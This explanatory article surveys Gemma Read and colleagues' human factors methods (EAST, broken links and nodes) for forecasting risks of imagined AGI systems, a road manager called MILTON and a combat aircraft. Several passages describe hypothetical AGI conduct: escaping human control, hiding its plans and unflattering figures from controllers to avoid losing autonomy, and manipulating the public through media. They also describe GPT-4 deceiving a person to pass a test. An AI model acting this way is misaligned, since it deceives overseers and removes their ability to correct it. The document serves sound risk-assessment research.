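# Gemma Read and colleagues on forecasting the risks of hypothetical AGI systems with EAST and related methods

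## How can anyone analyse the risks of an AGI system that does not exist?

Gemma Read is a professor of psychology at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, Australia, where she directs the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science. The discipline of human factors and ergonomics studies how people, technology and organisations work together, and designs for safety and performance. Since about 2020, Read and colleagues have applied its methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. They treat AGI as a future technology, so they invent a particular AGI system with a specific job, describe it in detail, and work through the description to find what could go wrong.

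Scott McLean led the group's literature review and its study of an imagined road manager, and Paul Salmon led the 2022 and 2024 papers on an imagined combat aircraft. Read is a co-author of all four papers. Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton supplied much of the method. Chris Baber, from the University of Birmingham's school of computer science, and Jason Thompson, of the University of Melbourne, are regular co-authors. Read's field is accidents and transport. Her staff page, UniSC's *Gemma Read*, lists a PhD in human factors from Monash University and first degrees in behavioural science and law. The Australian Research Council funded the AGI work as a three-year project, which UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes as an effort to design and test risk controls, measures that prevent or limit a risk.

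Accident researchers normally start from something that has happened, or from a workplace they can visit. With AGI they have neither.

### What the literature lacked

The group began by checking what others had published. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three academic databases on 26 August 2020 and found 136 records. They removed duplicates, then screened abstracts and full texts, which left 11 articles. The bibliographies of those articles yielded five more. Of the 16 articles reviewed, eight were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling, such as fault trees, which trace a bad outcome back through the combinations of events that could produce it. Two assessed existing standards and laws, and one was a survey of public opinion.

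The team sorted the risks in these articles into six categories:

- an AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers
- an AGI that receives unsafe goals or develops them
- the development of unsafe AGI, including the effects of a race to be first
- an AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI by present laws and risk procedures
- existential risks, meaning threats to humanity as a whole

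These categories overlap a good deal (an AGI with unsafe goals that escapes its owners and kills everyone belongs in at least three) and are very general, because most of the articles did not discuss a particular system. Only three of the 16 described what the AGI would do, and one of those descriptions amounted to an AI with malicious intent. No article dealt with weapons or healthcare. McLean and colleagues considered this lack of detail a serious fault, because formal risk assessment requires at least a description of the system's tasks and goals, so that an analyst can work out which steps might fail.

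The figure of 16 understates how much people had thought about the subject. The team included only peer-reviewed journal articles in English, which left out books, preprints and conference papers, though they acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. Formal work has also appeared since then, such as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which offers safety practitioners a framework for tracing how people could lose control of systems that include AI. The framework builds on STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model of safety as a problem of control and feedback, and on STPA, the hazard analysis method based on it.

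### Building an envisioned world

The group makes up for the missing detail with an envisioned world, a description of a future system that is full enough for analysts to study before anyone builds it. The idea predates the AGI work. Human factors researchers were writing in the 1990s about the "envisioned world problem", the difficulty of designing for workplaces that do not exist yet.

Salmon, Read, Thompson, McLean and Tony Carden demonstrated the approach for general readers in *The ghost of Christmas yet to come*, published in The Conversation in December 2020. They replaced Santa with an AGI called SantaNet, whose goal is to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night, and went through the job in order. To learn who has been good, SantaNet might put every child under covert surveillance all year. To keep the deliveries manageable, it might raise the bar for "good"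 or give children incentives to misbehave. Making toys for some two billion children could consume the Earth's resources, and supplying coal to the naughty ones would mean mining on a huge scale. The researchers also ask what SantaNet would do if somebody denied its delivery drones access to airspace on Christmas Eve. Each harm comes from a sensible way of doing one part of the job, without any ill will, and the researchers could find the harms only because they had first broken the job into parts.

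SantaNet is a humorous example of the method. For a full study, the team builds the imagined system much more carefully. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes how they did this for MILTON, an imagined AGI that runs the roads of one Australian state around 2050. They held three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which tasks in running a road system an AGI could take over from people. In the other two, they wrote down MILTON's goals, then asked what people, machines and infrastructure it would consist of, what the law and ethics would require of it (privacy and fairness, for instance), and whether road users would trust it. They drew on their experience in road safety research and on a STAMP diagram of who controls what in Australia's present road system.

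The workshops produced a Work Domain Analysis, which maps a system on five levels, from its purposes at the top to its physical objects at the bottom. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit*, a study of hospital nursing, turns the levels into plain questions. The table below applies similar questions to an invented railway crossing with a keeper.

| Level | Question | At the crossing |
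| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | Why does the system exist? | To let trains and road traffic cross safely |
| Values and priority measures | How do we know it is succeeding? | No collisions, little delay |
| Purpose-related functions | What must happen? | Warn road users, stop road traffic |
| Object-related processes | What can the objects do? | Block the road, make a noise |
| Physical objects | What is there? | Barriers, bell, telephone |

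Lines join the entries on neighbouring levels. Analysts follow a line upward from an entry to see why it is there, and downward to see how it happens. The barriers, for example, block the road, which stops the traffic and so prevents collisions. Analysts don't tie the map to any particular event or actor. *What's in a game?* maps elite football in a similar way, and its functions are attacking, defending and keeping possession, whoever is playing. Leaving out actors suits a system in which nobody has yet decided whether people or the machine will do each job.

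### EAST: tasks, agents and information

The group uses EAST, the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, to show who has to tell whom what, which a map of purposes and objects leaves out. Stanton and others first proposed the method in 2005. Analysts have since applied it to naval warfare, air traffic control, railway maintenance and the emergency services, according to Waterson, Robertson, Cooke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*. EAST is based on distributed situation awareness, the idea that knowledge of what is going on is spread across all the people and machines in a system rather than held by any one of them. The analyst therefore has to represent the whole system, and does so with three networks.

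The task network contains the jobs that someone or something must do. In the road study, McLean and colleagues linked two tasks if the system would carry them out in sequence or together, if the outcome of one would influence the other, or if one depended on the other being complete. For example, they linked managing the roads to public relations because the first influences the second. The influence rule is so broad that a determined analyst could use it to link almost any two tasks.

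The nodes in the social network are agents, which can be people, machines or organisations, such as a pedestrian, a phone app or a regulator. The analysts link two agents if they expect them to interact while doing their tasks, by talking, exchanging data or giving feedback. The nodes in the third network are pieces of information, such as "traffic status" or "crash data", and the analysts link those that are related.

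Analysts can check such networks against recordings or interviews when the system exists. For MILTON, the team relied on published literature, the Work Domain Analysis, the STAMP diagram and its own judgement. Six of the authors met in person for two days to draw the networks. Stanton and Baber reviewed them, and the six then revised them until they all agreed.

The three networks become useful for risk work once the analysts combine them. A composite network lists the information that has to pass along each link between two tasks or two agents. It takes the form of a long table, with a sender, a receiver and an item of information in every row.

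Analysts also measure the networks. Density is the number of links present divided by the number possible. A link has a direction, and each of *n* nodes could send to *n* − 1 others, so

density = edges ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

where an edge is a single one-way link. MILTON's task network has five tasks and 15 edges, which gives 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

Four further measures describe single nodes. Out-degree centrality counts the links going out of a node and in-degree centrality counts those coming in, each as a share of the other nodes. Closeness centrality is high for a node that can reach all the others in few steps. Betweenness centrality is high for a node that often lies on the shortest route between two others, and so could delay or alter what passes between them. The team calls a node "key" on a given measure if it scores at least one standard deviation above the network's mean. This cut-off is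 a convention and is relative to the network, so a key node is not necessarily important in absolute terms.

### Breaking the links

The broken-links extension, EAST-BL, is the step that identifies risks. Stanton and Harvey introduced it in 2017 in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*. They wanted to replace the usual checklists of human error, and proposed treating accidents as failures to pass on information. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, nobody had told the bridge that the bow doors were open. In the Kegworth air disaster of 1989, the pilots shut down the wrong engine because their instruments did not make clear which one was on fire. Earlier analysts had looked for broken links of this kind after an accident, but Stanton and Harvey supposed in advance that links had broken, to identify what could go wrong.

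Stanton and Harvey's test case was a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets imitate missiles by flying low over the sea, so that a frigate's crew can practise detecting them. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, the instrument that gives an accurate height above the water, and in 2000 one of the jets struck the sea. The Navy raised the minimum height, then raised it again after less experienced pilots joined the programme. Using two interviews with an expert and official documents, Stanton and Harvey drew a social network of seven agents with 19 links (one agent is the sea, which sends information but receives none), a task network of ten tasks with 12 links, and an information network of 25 items. They broke no links in the information network because, they argued, information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on or use it.

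Breaking the 31 social and task links produced 137 risks, because most links carry several items and each item gets its own entry. For instance, the officer responsible for the risk to life should pass eight kinds of information to the pilot, and the pilot should pass eight back, which makes 16 entries from one pair of agents.

Stanton and Harvey put most stress on their finding that risk moved around the system. A higher minimum altitude protects the pilot, but a jet at that height no longer resembles a missile skimming the waves, so the frigate's crew train against an unrealistic threat and are in more danger in a real attack. This is a good example of an emergent risk, which arises from interactions between the parts of a system and not from the failure of one part. It is weaker as evidence for the method, because Stanton and Harvey already mention the loss of training value in their history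 of the exercise, before they draw any network.

For each row of the composite table, the analyst supposes that the item of information does not get through and writes down what would follow. Stanton and Harvey added a mitigation to each entry. In the MILTON study, one analyst wrote the entries, a second reviewed them, and the rest of the team then revised and agreed on the list. Two authors then coded every risk by the goal it threatened, and a risk could count under more than one goal.

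A small invented example shows the whole sequence. A signaller, a train driver and a crossing keeper run the same crossing. These three agents allow 3 × 2 = 6 one-way links. The signaller exchanges messages with both of the others, but the driver and the keeper have no contact, so four links exist and the density is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The composite table has four rows.

| From | To | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
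| Signaller | Train driver | Permission to proceed |
| Train driver | Signaller | Train position |
| Signaller | Crossing keeper | Train approaching |
| Crossing keeper | Signaller | Barriers closed |

The signaller sends to both other agents, so its out-degree centrality is 1.00, while the driver and the keeper score 0.50 each. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the threshold is 0.96. The signaller exceeds it and is therefore a key node, as it is on the other three measures. Betweenness is the most informative measure, because any information the driver and the keeper need about each other has to go through the signaller.

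Now remove "train approaching" from the third row. The entry might read:

| From | To | Information not transferred | Resulting risk | Possible control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signaller | Crossing keeper | Train approaching | The keeper does not know a train is due and leaves the barriers open, so a train may hit a vehicle on the crossing | A detector on the track that sounds an alarm at the crossing without going through the signaller |

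Removing "barriers closed" instead produces a less serious risk. The signaller doesn't know that the road is clear and holds the train, which delays it but hurts nobody. An analyst would code the first as a safety risk and the second as an efficiency risk. The centrality scores help the analyst judge where problems would spread, but they do not affect which risks are listed, because the analyst breaks every link.

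Entries of this kind do not include probabilities. Stanton and Harvey write that the aim is to make analysts aware of possible breakdowns, not to predict accidents. They also broke only one link at a time and left the effects of several links failing together to later work.

### Breaking the nodes

A broken link means that a message does not arrive. SantaNet's harms, such as the surveillance of children, could occur even if every message arrived, because they come from how the system pursues its goal. To look for risks like these, the group returns to the Work Domain Analysis and applies an extension called broken nodes. The analyst takes each entry on the map, at all five levels, and works out what follows if it fails or if the system does not achieve it.

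Suppose the node "warn road users" breaks at the crossing. Cars drive onto the line whether the bell was faulty, the keeper was asleep or the signaller never rang. The node entry covers all these causes, but it is vaguer about what to fix than the link entry, which identified one cause and a specific remedy. An analyst can also break a value, which has no counterpart in EAST-BL. If the system fails on "little delay", impatient drivers may start weaving round the closed barriers, making a collision more likely even though every message got through and every object worked.

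*Pathways to Failure?*, an earlier exploratory study, used the same kind of map to predict how road users and trains could collide at real level crossings, and recommended comparing such predictions with actual events. King, Read and Salmon, in *Identifying risk controls for future advanced brain-computer interfaces*, used Work Domain Analysis on another future technology. For AGI, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, applied broken nodes to the imagined combat aircraft, and Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, combined them with broken links. The term "broken nodes" can be confusing because Stanton (2023), in *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, uses it for a way of analysing past events with EAST.

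## What did the road transport study find?

McLean and colleagues identified 363 risks in a road system run by an imagined AGI called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network). They derived each risk by supposing that one piece of information failed to pass between two tasks or two agents. About half of the risks threaten safety, and 21 could end with MILTON outside human control. They also describe more dramatic dangers, such as a campaign by MILTON against human drivers, but they added those when discussing the model and did not derive them this way.

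### The imagined road manager

A state government would own and control MILTON. The study covers the system's first roll-out, around 2050, a date the team chose to fit published estimates that AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2070. By then, fully autonomous vehicles would share the roads with partly automated ones and cars driven by people.

MILTON would control autonomous vehicles, electronic signs, surveillance systems and any road infrastructure with built-in sensors or controls. It would reach everyone else through apps, radio, news media, social media and in-vehicle displays. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists would monitor MILTON.

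The team gave MILTON four goals and defined each of them broadly:

- Safety covers preventing crashes and injuries, and also improving road users' behaviour, vehicles and infrastructure.
- Efficiency means less congestion, shorter journeys and better movement of freight.
- The environmental goal is to cut emissions and air pollution and to protect natural resources.
- The economic goal is to reduce the cost of the transport system while generating economic growth.

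These goals can conflict, since more freight may increase both growth and pollution. McLean and colleagues suggest that developers may need priority levels or trade-off rules to settle these conflicts, but they do not specify any for MILTON.

McLean, Read, Thompson, Carden, King and Salmon drew the networks, and four of the six, including Read, worked out which information each link should carry. McLean then broke the links, and Salmon was the first to review the results. King sorted the final set of risks into categories, and McLean checked the sorting.

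### Tasks, agents and information

| Network | Nodes | Reported links | Density | Key nodes, according to the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 5 | 15 | .75 | AGI system operations, managing public relations |
| Agents | 33 | 546 | .51 | Personal apps, police, social media |
| Information | 41 | 433 | .27 | AGI behaviour, incidents, objective functions, road user behaviour, options |

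"Objective functions" are the goals programmed into MILTON, and "options" are the courses of action it generates.

The five tasks are road system operations, road system monitoring, AGI system operations, AGI system management and managing public relations. Together they contain 37 sub-tasks. McLean and colleagues interpret the high density as a sign that the tasks depend closely on one another, so that poor road monitoring, for example, would soon lead to poor road operations. People monitor only one of the five tasks, AGI system management. It is also the least connected, sending information to two of the other four tasks and receiving it from two.

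Among the agents, personal apps score highest on all four centrality measures, and the police score second highest. Social media exceed the team's threshold for a key node on three of the measures. MILTON, which is meant to manage the roads, does not exceed it on any.

The authors infer from this network that MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, and would have to influence them through apps, radio, news media and social media. They support this by saying that apps and the two kinds of media have the highest closeness scores of all the agents. Their table partly contradicts that claim, since the police score .82 and the two kinds of media .78 each, but the general point about intermediaries still holds.

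They also consider the agent network unusually dense. An earlier EAST study of darknet markets found densities of .20 to .26 in networks of 12 or 13 agents, and density tends to fall as a network grows. But members of a darknet market have good reason to hide from each other, so the comparison with a public road system isn't very informative about MILTON.

In the information network, "AGI behaviour" is the only item that exceeds the threshold on all four measures. Many of the other high-scoring items also concern MILTON's own workings, such as its plans, its projections and its "imagination" (its simulations of different courses of action). Read and colleagues conclude that MILTON's controllers would need to know what MILTON is aware of, as well as what is happening on the roads.

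### A discrepancy in the agent network

McLean and colleagues state that the agent network includes only links between MILTON and other agents, and leaves out links such as those between governments and drivers. They report 546 links, but this rule allows at most 64, because MILTON has 32 possible partners and a link can run in either direction.

The scores of the individual agents show that the team measured a much larger network than the one it describes. MILTON's out-degree centrality of .59 means that it sends information to 19 of the other 32 agents, and its in-degree of .37 means that it receives information from 12. That makes 31 links, and all the rest join other agents to each other. (Even 546 may be wrong. Converting every agent's score back into a number of links gives a total of 584, whether one uses the outgoing or the incoming scores. The same check on the information network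 gives 443 links instead of the reported 433, which looks like a misprint, since 443 matches the reported density of .27 and 433 does not.)

The most likely explanation is that the team calculated its scores on a full network but broke only the links that involve MILTON. Every agent-to-agent risk in the paper's tables has MILTON at one end, and the team lists the missing interactions as a limitation. If this is right, the key agents and the risks come from two different networks. At most two of the police's 54 links are with MILTON, so their high scores come almost entirely from links that the team didn't break. A communication failure between the police and the emergency services, for instance, would not appear among the 363 risks.

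Breaking 31 links produced 222 risks, or about seven per link. At that rate, breaking 546 links would have produced nearly 4,000 risks, which may be why the team stopped at MILTON.

### The 363 risks

Of the 363 risks, 141 come from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. The table shows how often the team used each category.

| Category | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
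| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All category codes | 185 | 303 | 488 |
| Separate risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

There are more codes than risks because one risk can have several codes. For example, if MILTON has no information about the status of the connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so the team counted that risk under both goals. The first four categories are MILTON's stated goals. The team added the other five as needed and did not define them in the same way.

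A typical safety entry concerns crash and injury data that MILTON should send to the state government. Suppose that by 2050 connected autonomous vehicles are colliding with each other in a new way, and MILTON has the data but the government does not receive them. Officials miss the trend and leave road safety policy unchanged, so the crashes continue. The harm comes from a government that could have acted but did not know it should, rather than from a driving error by MILTON or a vehicle breakdown. Testing MILTON on its own would probably not reveal this risk.

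Other entries are more obvious. Drivers of partly automated vehicles plan unsafe trips if they don't receive updates on road conditions. Without traffic data from the connected vehicles, MILTON plans routes badly and the road system becomes less efficient. Without financial data from MILTON, freight companies budget poorly.

The loss-of-control entries mostly concern what MILTON's human controllers know about it. In one, the controllers don't receive the plans MILTON should send them, so they can't compare these with the plans it was programmed to follow. They then have no idea what MILTON intends to do and cannot keep an appropriate level of control over it. Similar entries cover MILTON's behaviour, awareness and imagined scenarios.

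One loss-of-control entry runs in the opposite direction, from AGI system management to AGI system operations, and involves MILTON failing to receive its objective functions. Read and colleagues reason that MILTON might then choose its own and leave its operators' control to pursue them.

The entry leaves out steps between missing information and lost control. Controllers who receive MILTON's plans still have to understand them, object in time and have some means of stopping the system. McLean and colleagues say that MILTON might withhold information "intentionally or unintentionally", but they put both possibilities in the same row of the table. A second data connection might fix a fault, but a system that deliberately hides its plans could hide them on both connections. Another entry begins with MILTON's controllers not receiving the reasons for its decisions, which leads them to mistrust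 it, and ends with MILTON becoming dishonest towards them. McLean and colleagues do not explain there why the controllers' mistrust would have that effect.

Public relations is the third-largest category, and the authors present it as a risk that earlier AGI research had not identified. In one entry, financial data never reach the public, so road users come to distrust MILTON. The authors warn that enough distrust could lead to MILTON's removal, which they treat as a risk to the road system. It would be one if MILTON were doing its job well, but the category doesn't account for the possibility that MILTON is doing its job badly, in which case the public's ability to have it removed would be a safeguard.

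### What the counts mean

The figure of 363 counts table rows, so it depends on how finely the analysts divided the information and how many links they drew. The 15 links between tasks produced 141 risks, or more than nine each. Stanton and Harvey found 137 risks from 31 links in their naval case, or about four each. This difference doesn't show that managing roads is more dangerous than training a frigate's crew.

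The same caution applies to comparisons between categories. Safety has almost nine times as many codes as the environment, but the information network has several items that bear on safety, including crash data, hazards, incidents, road conditions and road user behaviour. All six environmental risks in the paper's tables come from a single item, "environmental data", and all six economic risks come from "financial data". If the team had split environmental data into emissions, noise and water pollution, the environmental count could have roughly tripled with no change to the imagined roads. The counts also don't reflect severity, since a late bus and a fatal crash can each take up one row.

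McLean and colleagues write that more than 80 per cent of the risks related to safety and efficiency. The two categories total 315 codes, equal to 87 per cent of the 363 risks, but this counts any risk with both codes twice. The claim is true only if no more than 24 risks have both codes, and McLean and colleagues say that multiple codes were common.

The team's "core finding", that missing information could harm MILTON's ability to learn and improve, has a bigger problem. The team coded each risk a second time, by whether it would hold back improvements to MILTON, the road system or both.

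| What the risk would hold back | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MILTON | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| The road system | 23 | 163 | 186 |
| Both | 62 | 46 | 108 |
| Any of these | 141 | 221 | 362 |

All but one of the 363 risks received a code. A category that includes almost every risk cannot show which ones matter most for learning. The result was also almost inevitable, because the method removes information, and a system that learns from information will learn less without it. Read and colleagues concede that the point may seem obvious, but argue that earlier work on AGI risk rarely considered which data a particular system would need. As a present-day example of the problem, they cite police crash reports, which often serve legal purposes and omit details that would help prevent crashes.

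Of the risks between tasks, 84 per cent would hold back MILTON itself, alone or together with the roads, compared with only 26 per cent of the risks between agents. One possible reason is that MILTON sends information to more agents than it receives it from, so a broken link more often leaves another agent uninformed. For example, if MILTON doesn't receive complaints from the public, it loses a way to improve, but if a vehicle manufacturer doesn't receive crash data, this mainly affects the next generation of cars.

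### Dangers the authors added in discussion

The paper's most alarming scenario depends on messages getting through, so a broken link can't produce it. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON could use social media, news media and apps to manipulate road users. It might decide that human drivers are too fallible and run a campaign to remove them from the roads. It might also lobby governments, persuade insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads less usable for people who drive themselves. The network analysis contributed only the idea that MILTON would depend on intermediaries to reach the public, and McLean and colleagues supplied the motive and the tactics.

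They also suggest that MILTON could hide figures that reflect badly on it, such as rising deaths or emissions, to avoid a punishment such as losing some of its autonomy. This is closer to the broken-links results, since the controllers would fail to receive information, but they have again added the motive. Judging by the three self-preservation codes, the team seems to have found something similar while breaking links. But none of the 30 entries printed in the paper's tables is an example, so readers cannot follow the reasoning from the missing information to the outcome.

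The authors explain why MILTON might behave like this using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued in 2012 that sufficiently intelligent agents will adopt certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any final goal. As an early sign of such behaviour, the authors cite a case that OpenAI reported in 2023, in which its GPT-4 model pretended to be a human with impaired vision to get a person to help it past a test designed to keep out machines. The case gives some support to the general worry, but it is not evidence for or against the links in MILTON's networks.

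The authors also suggest that MILTON, as it learns, might recommend abolishing road transport altogether. They cite a worldwide toll of 1.35 million deaths and 50 million injuries a year, and roads are also expensive and polluting. A system that took its safety and environmental goals literally could conclude that it would be best to have no road network. Its economic goal, which includes growth, would count against this, and the government could presumably reject the recommendation. Still, the scenario illustrates the same point as SantaNet.

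Two of McLean and colleagues' concerns arise from the size of MILTON's job. With 37 sub-tasks, MILTON might drop some or merge them into combinations that make no sense to the people working with it. To do what its owners had asked, it would also need to monitor road users very widely and collect information on their satisfaction, health and wellbeing. This surveillance would be a drawback even if MILTON worked as intended, with every link intact. The researchers ask how much of it society would accept, but don't answer.

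## What did the combat aircraft studies find, and what controls do the authors propose?

In the road study, most of the harm came from messages that failed to arrive. The same researchers concluded from the aircraft studies that the most critical risks arise when an AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other things people value, or when it becomes so intelligent that people can no longer manage it. They were less concerned about an aircraft performing badly. They propose three classes of control: on the developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system around it.

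### Three papers about an imagined aircraft

The studies concern a hypothetical uncrewed combat aerial vehicle (UCAV), an armed aircraft with no one on board, controlled by an AGI. Existing uncrewed aircraft are much less independent. A pilot flies the MQ-9A Reaper, for years the mainstay of Western drone operations, over a satellite link. The newer collaborative combat aircraft are semi-autonomous, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's Air and Space Power Centre (2025), and are designed to work with people rather than replace them.

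The same eight researchers wrote all three aircraft papers and the MILTON study. In 2022 Salmon and colleagues applied the broken nodes method, which assumes that each element on a map of the system has failed, one at a time. In *Summoning the demon?*, a short 2023 conference paper, Read, Salmon and colleagues reported on using three methods. They call this a "many model" approach, and it is appealing because one method may catch what another misses. In 2024 Salmon and colleagues combined broken nodes with broken links and identified five categories of risk.

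Read's 2023 paper states its main finding in almost the same words as the 2022 paper, though it used three methods instead of one. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the finding doesn't depend on a quirk of one method. But the same eight people supplied the judgement each time, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate teams reaching the same conclusion would be.

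Broken nodes are well suited to finding this kind of risk, because an analyst can break a value such as "avoid harm to civilians" while all the aircraft's equipment keeps working. The analyst still has to think of why the aircraft would harm civilians.

The method suits superintelligence less well, because an aircraft that became more intelligent than its commanders could still perform every function on the map, except perhaps staying under their command.

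### Five categories of risk

The table takes the name of each category in its ordinary sense and adds an invented example.

| Category | Meaning | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-optimal performance | The aircraft does its job badly | In thick cloud, it mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher |
| Goal alignment | The aircraft pursues its goal in a way that people did not want | Told to cut enemy supplies, it destroys a bridge that a town's ambulances rely on |
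| Super-intelligence | The aircraft becomes too capable for people to manage | Its commanders cannot follow its plans, so their approval means nothing |
| Over-control | Control becomes excessive | Every change of course needs a commander's approval, so the aircraft cannot dodge a missile |
| Enfeeblement | People lose abilities because they depend on the AGI | After ten years, no officer can plan an air operation without it |

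"Over-control" is the least clear of these names. In the example, people control the aircraft too tightly, but the term could equally describe an aircraft that takes over people's decisions, which would need the opposite remedy.

Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks. One example is the aircraft mistaking a lorry for a launcher, which is a familiar sort of fault. A defence ministry can detect it by setting a standard for how accurately the aircraft must identify vehicles and testing a prototype against that standard in cloudy weather. If the prototype falls short, the ministry can send it back.

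The destroyed bridge would be harder to catch through testing, because the aircraft cut the supplies as its commanders had asked and would score well on any test of that task. To catch the problem, its designers would have had to think of the ambulances beforehand and write them into the requirements. Superintelligence also makes testing harder, because an AGI that keeps learning may be far more capable a year after a test, and testers may eventually be unable to judge its behaviour.

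Salmon and colleagues say that conventional safety management has not encountered or dealt with either goal alignment or superintelligence risks. This is plainly right for superintelligence but a little strong for goal alignment, since safety managers have long dealt with people who meet a target by sacrificing something else, such as a factory manager who skips maintenance to keep up production. However, the manager knows that maintenance matters and can lose his job for neglecting it. Safety rules rely on that shared understanding, and designers cannot assume that an AGI would have it.

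An unranked list of risks also isn't enough to show that these are the "most critical", so someone has to judge separately how serious they are. That judgement is reasonable here, because people can usually ground an aircraft that performs badly, but a superintelligent one might prevent them from doing so.

### Three classes of control

Salmon and colleagues call for new controls for the risks that existing processes don't cover. They group these into the same three classes that UniSC describes for its AGI project:

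- controls that make sure designers and developers create safe AGI
- controls built into the AGI, such as common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules
- controls in the wider system, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure

The project grew out of earlier work that included *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021). Peter Hancock is a human factors researcher at the University of Central Florida. The three used "Prometheus", an imagined AGI from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, to consider what human factors could contribute. They reviewed 15 categories of human factors methods and concluded that all of them could help in designing an AGI, although some would need extending.

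These classes are broad headings, and the road study supplies some more specific proposals to put under them.

McLean and colleagues want developers to train an AGI on complete, diverse and high-quality data. They admit that little is known about how well AI performs when data are missing. They cite evidence that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, performed well with some numerical data missing, but that is very different from running a road network on partial information. Completeness is also hard to achieve, because developers can't easily tell what a data set lacks until something goes wrong.

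Outside inspection is another way to control developers. METR, a non-profit organisation, has already evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

**Inside the AGI.** McLean and colleagues expect an AGI to rely on abductive reasoning, inferring the most plausible explanation from incomplete evidence. They suggest giving it common-sense knowledge, so that it can judge whether data are accurate, and designing it to keep working when information is missing or unexpected. If MILTON suddenly received no speed readings from a motorway, the traffic might have stopped or a sensor might have failed. A robust system would consider both explanations and look for other evidence before rerouting thousands of cars through a nearby village.

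The road study's suggested rules for trading off goals belong here too. An invented rule for the combat aircraft shows how much depends on the details. Let the aircraft attack whenever

score = *V* − *w* × *D*

is above zero, where *V* is the military value of the target, *D* is the expected number of civilian deaths and *w* is the weight given to each death. For a target worth 10, with four expected deaths and a weight of 2, the score is 10 − 8 = 2, and the aircraft attacks. Raising the weight to 3 brings the score down to −2 and stops the attack. But a target worth 13 would bring it back above zero, and a valuable enough target could justify any number of deaths.

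A fixed limit, by contrast, applies however valuable the target is. For example, the aircraft might be forbidden to attack when it expects more than one civilian death. But the aircraft makes that estimate itself. If its goals strongly favored attacking, it could put the figure at 0.9 and stay within the limit, so someone else has to be able to check its reasoning.

Defence companies are already describing similar controls. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) opens with a team of drones that finds a target, plans a route, chooses which of its aircraft should strike and then stops, because a person must make the next decision. The company describes this as permission to act within a clearly defined boundary. The scene is an illustration in a manufacturer's article, so it doesn't show how well drones would keep to such a boundary. The control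 also depends on the drones recognising the boundary.

**The wider system.** McLean and colleagues want people to oversee an AGI's reasoning and correct it. To do that, MILTON's controllers would need access to its "mind", including its data, simulations and plans. The authors call this "explainable SA" (situation awareness) and regard it as a critical design requirement. This control belongs partly inside the AGI and partly in the wider system, because the designers have to build a system whose plans people can read, and the organisation running it has to employ people with the time and authority to act on them.

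The most concrete of the road study's proposals, better data and robustness to missing information, mainly prevent poor performance, a kind of risk that Salmon and colleagues think existing processes can mostly handle. Trade-off rules and access to the AGI's plans address the graver risks, but McLean and colleagues develop these proposals much less. For instance, they don't explain how controllers would understand the plans of a system more intelligent than they are. None of the road study's proposals is aimed at enfeeblement.

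### Who would apply the controls?

In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, Read, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined who writes regulations, enforces them and finds out whether they work when a new kind of road technology arrives in Australia. Their study produced the STAMP diagram that the MILTON team drew on.

In the diagram, controls such as laws, standards and funding run down from each level to the next, and feedback such as reports and lobbying runs back up. Thirteen international actors, including foreign vehicle manufacturers, influence the system from the top. Below them, the diagram divides into design and construction on one side and operations on the other, each with five levels starting with parliaments. Australian states make road safety laws, but the federal government makes communications laws, so cars that exchange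 wireless messages come under both.

Read and colleagues drafted the diagram in three two-hour workshops, then had ten outside experts check it. The experts worked in government, universities, technology development and consulting, and had spent an average of more than 18 years in road transport roles outside their current jobs. To prompt discussion, the researchers asked them to consider two technologies far more limited than MILTON: AI cameras that detect drivers using their phones, and highly automated vehicles.

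Read, McLean and Salmon then looked for gaps by reviewing the experts' discussion, drawing on their own knowledge, and comparing the diagram with published ones for civil aviation, rail, construction and a military missile simulation. When another field had a control that roads lacked, they asked whether it would help with new road technology. They ignored differences that came only from the nature of the work, such as terrain warnings in aircraft.

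They found gaps in controls, such as legislation, and in feedback, such as monitoring for behavioural adaptation, which is how people change their behaviour once a technology arrives. For instance, drivers might pay less attention as their cars take over more of the driving, and a regulator that only counted crashes would learn of this late.

Comparing industries is a sensible way to find controls that road transport has neglected, but it works poorly for AGI because no industry has yet had to manage a superintelligent machine. Read and colleagues also warn that technology now develops so fast that a control may be out of date before governments have fully put it in place.

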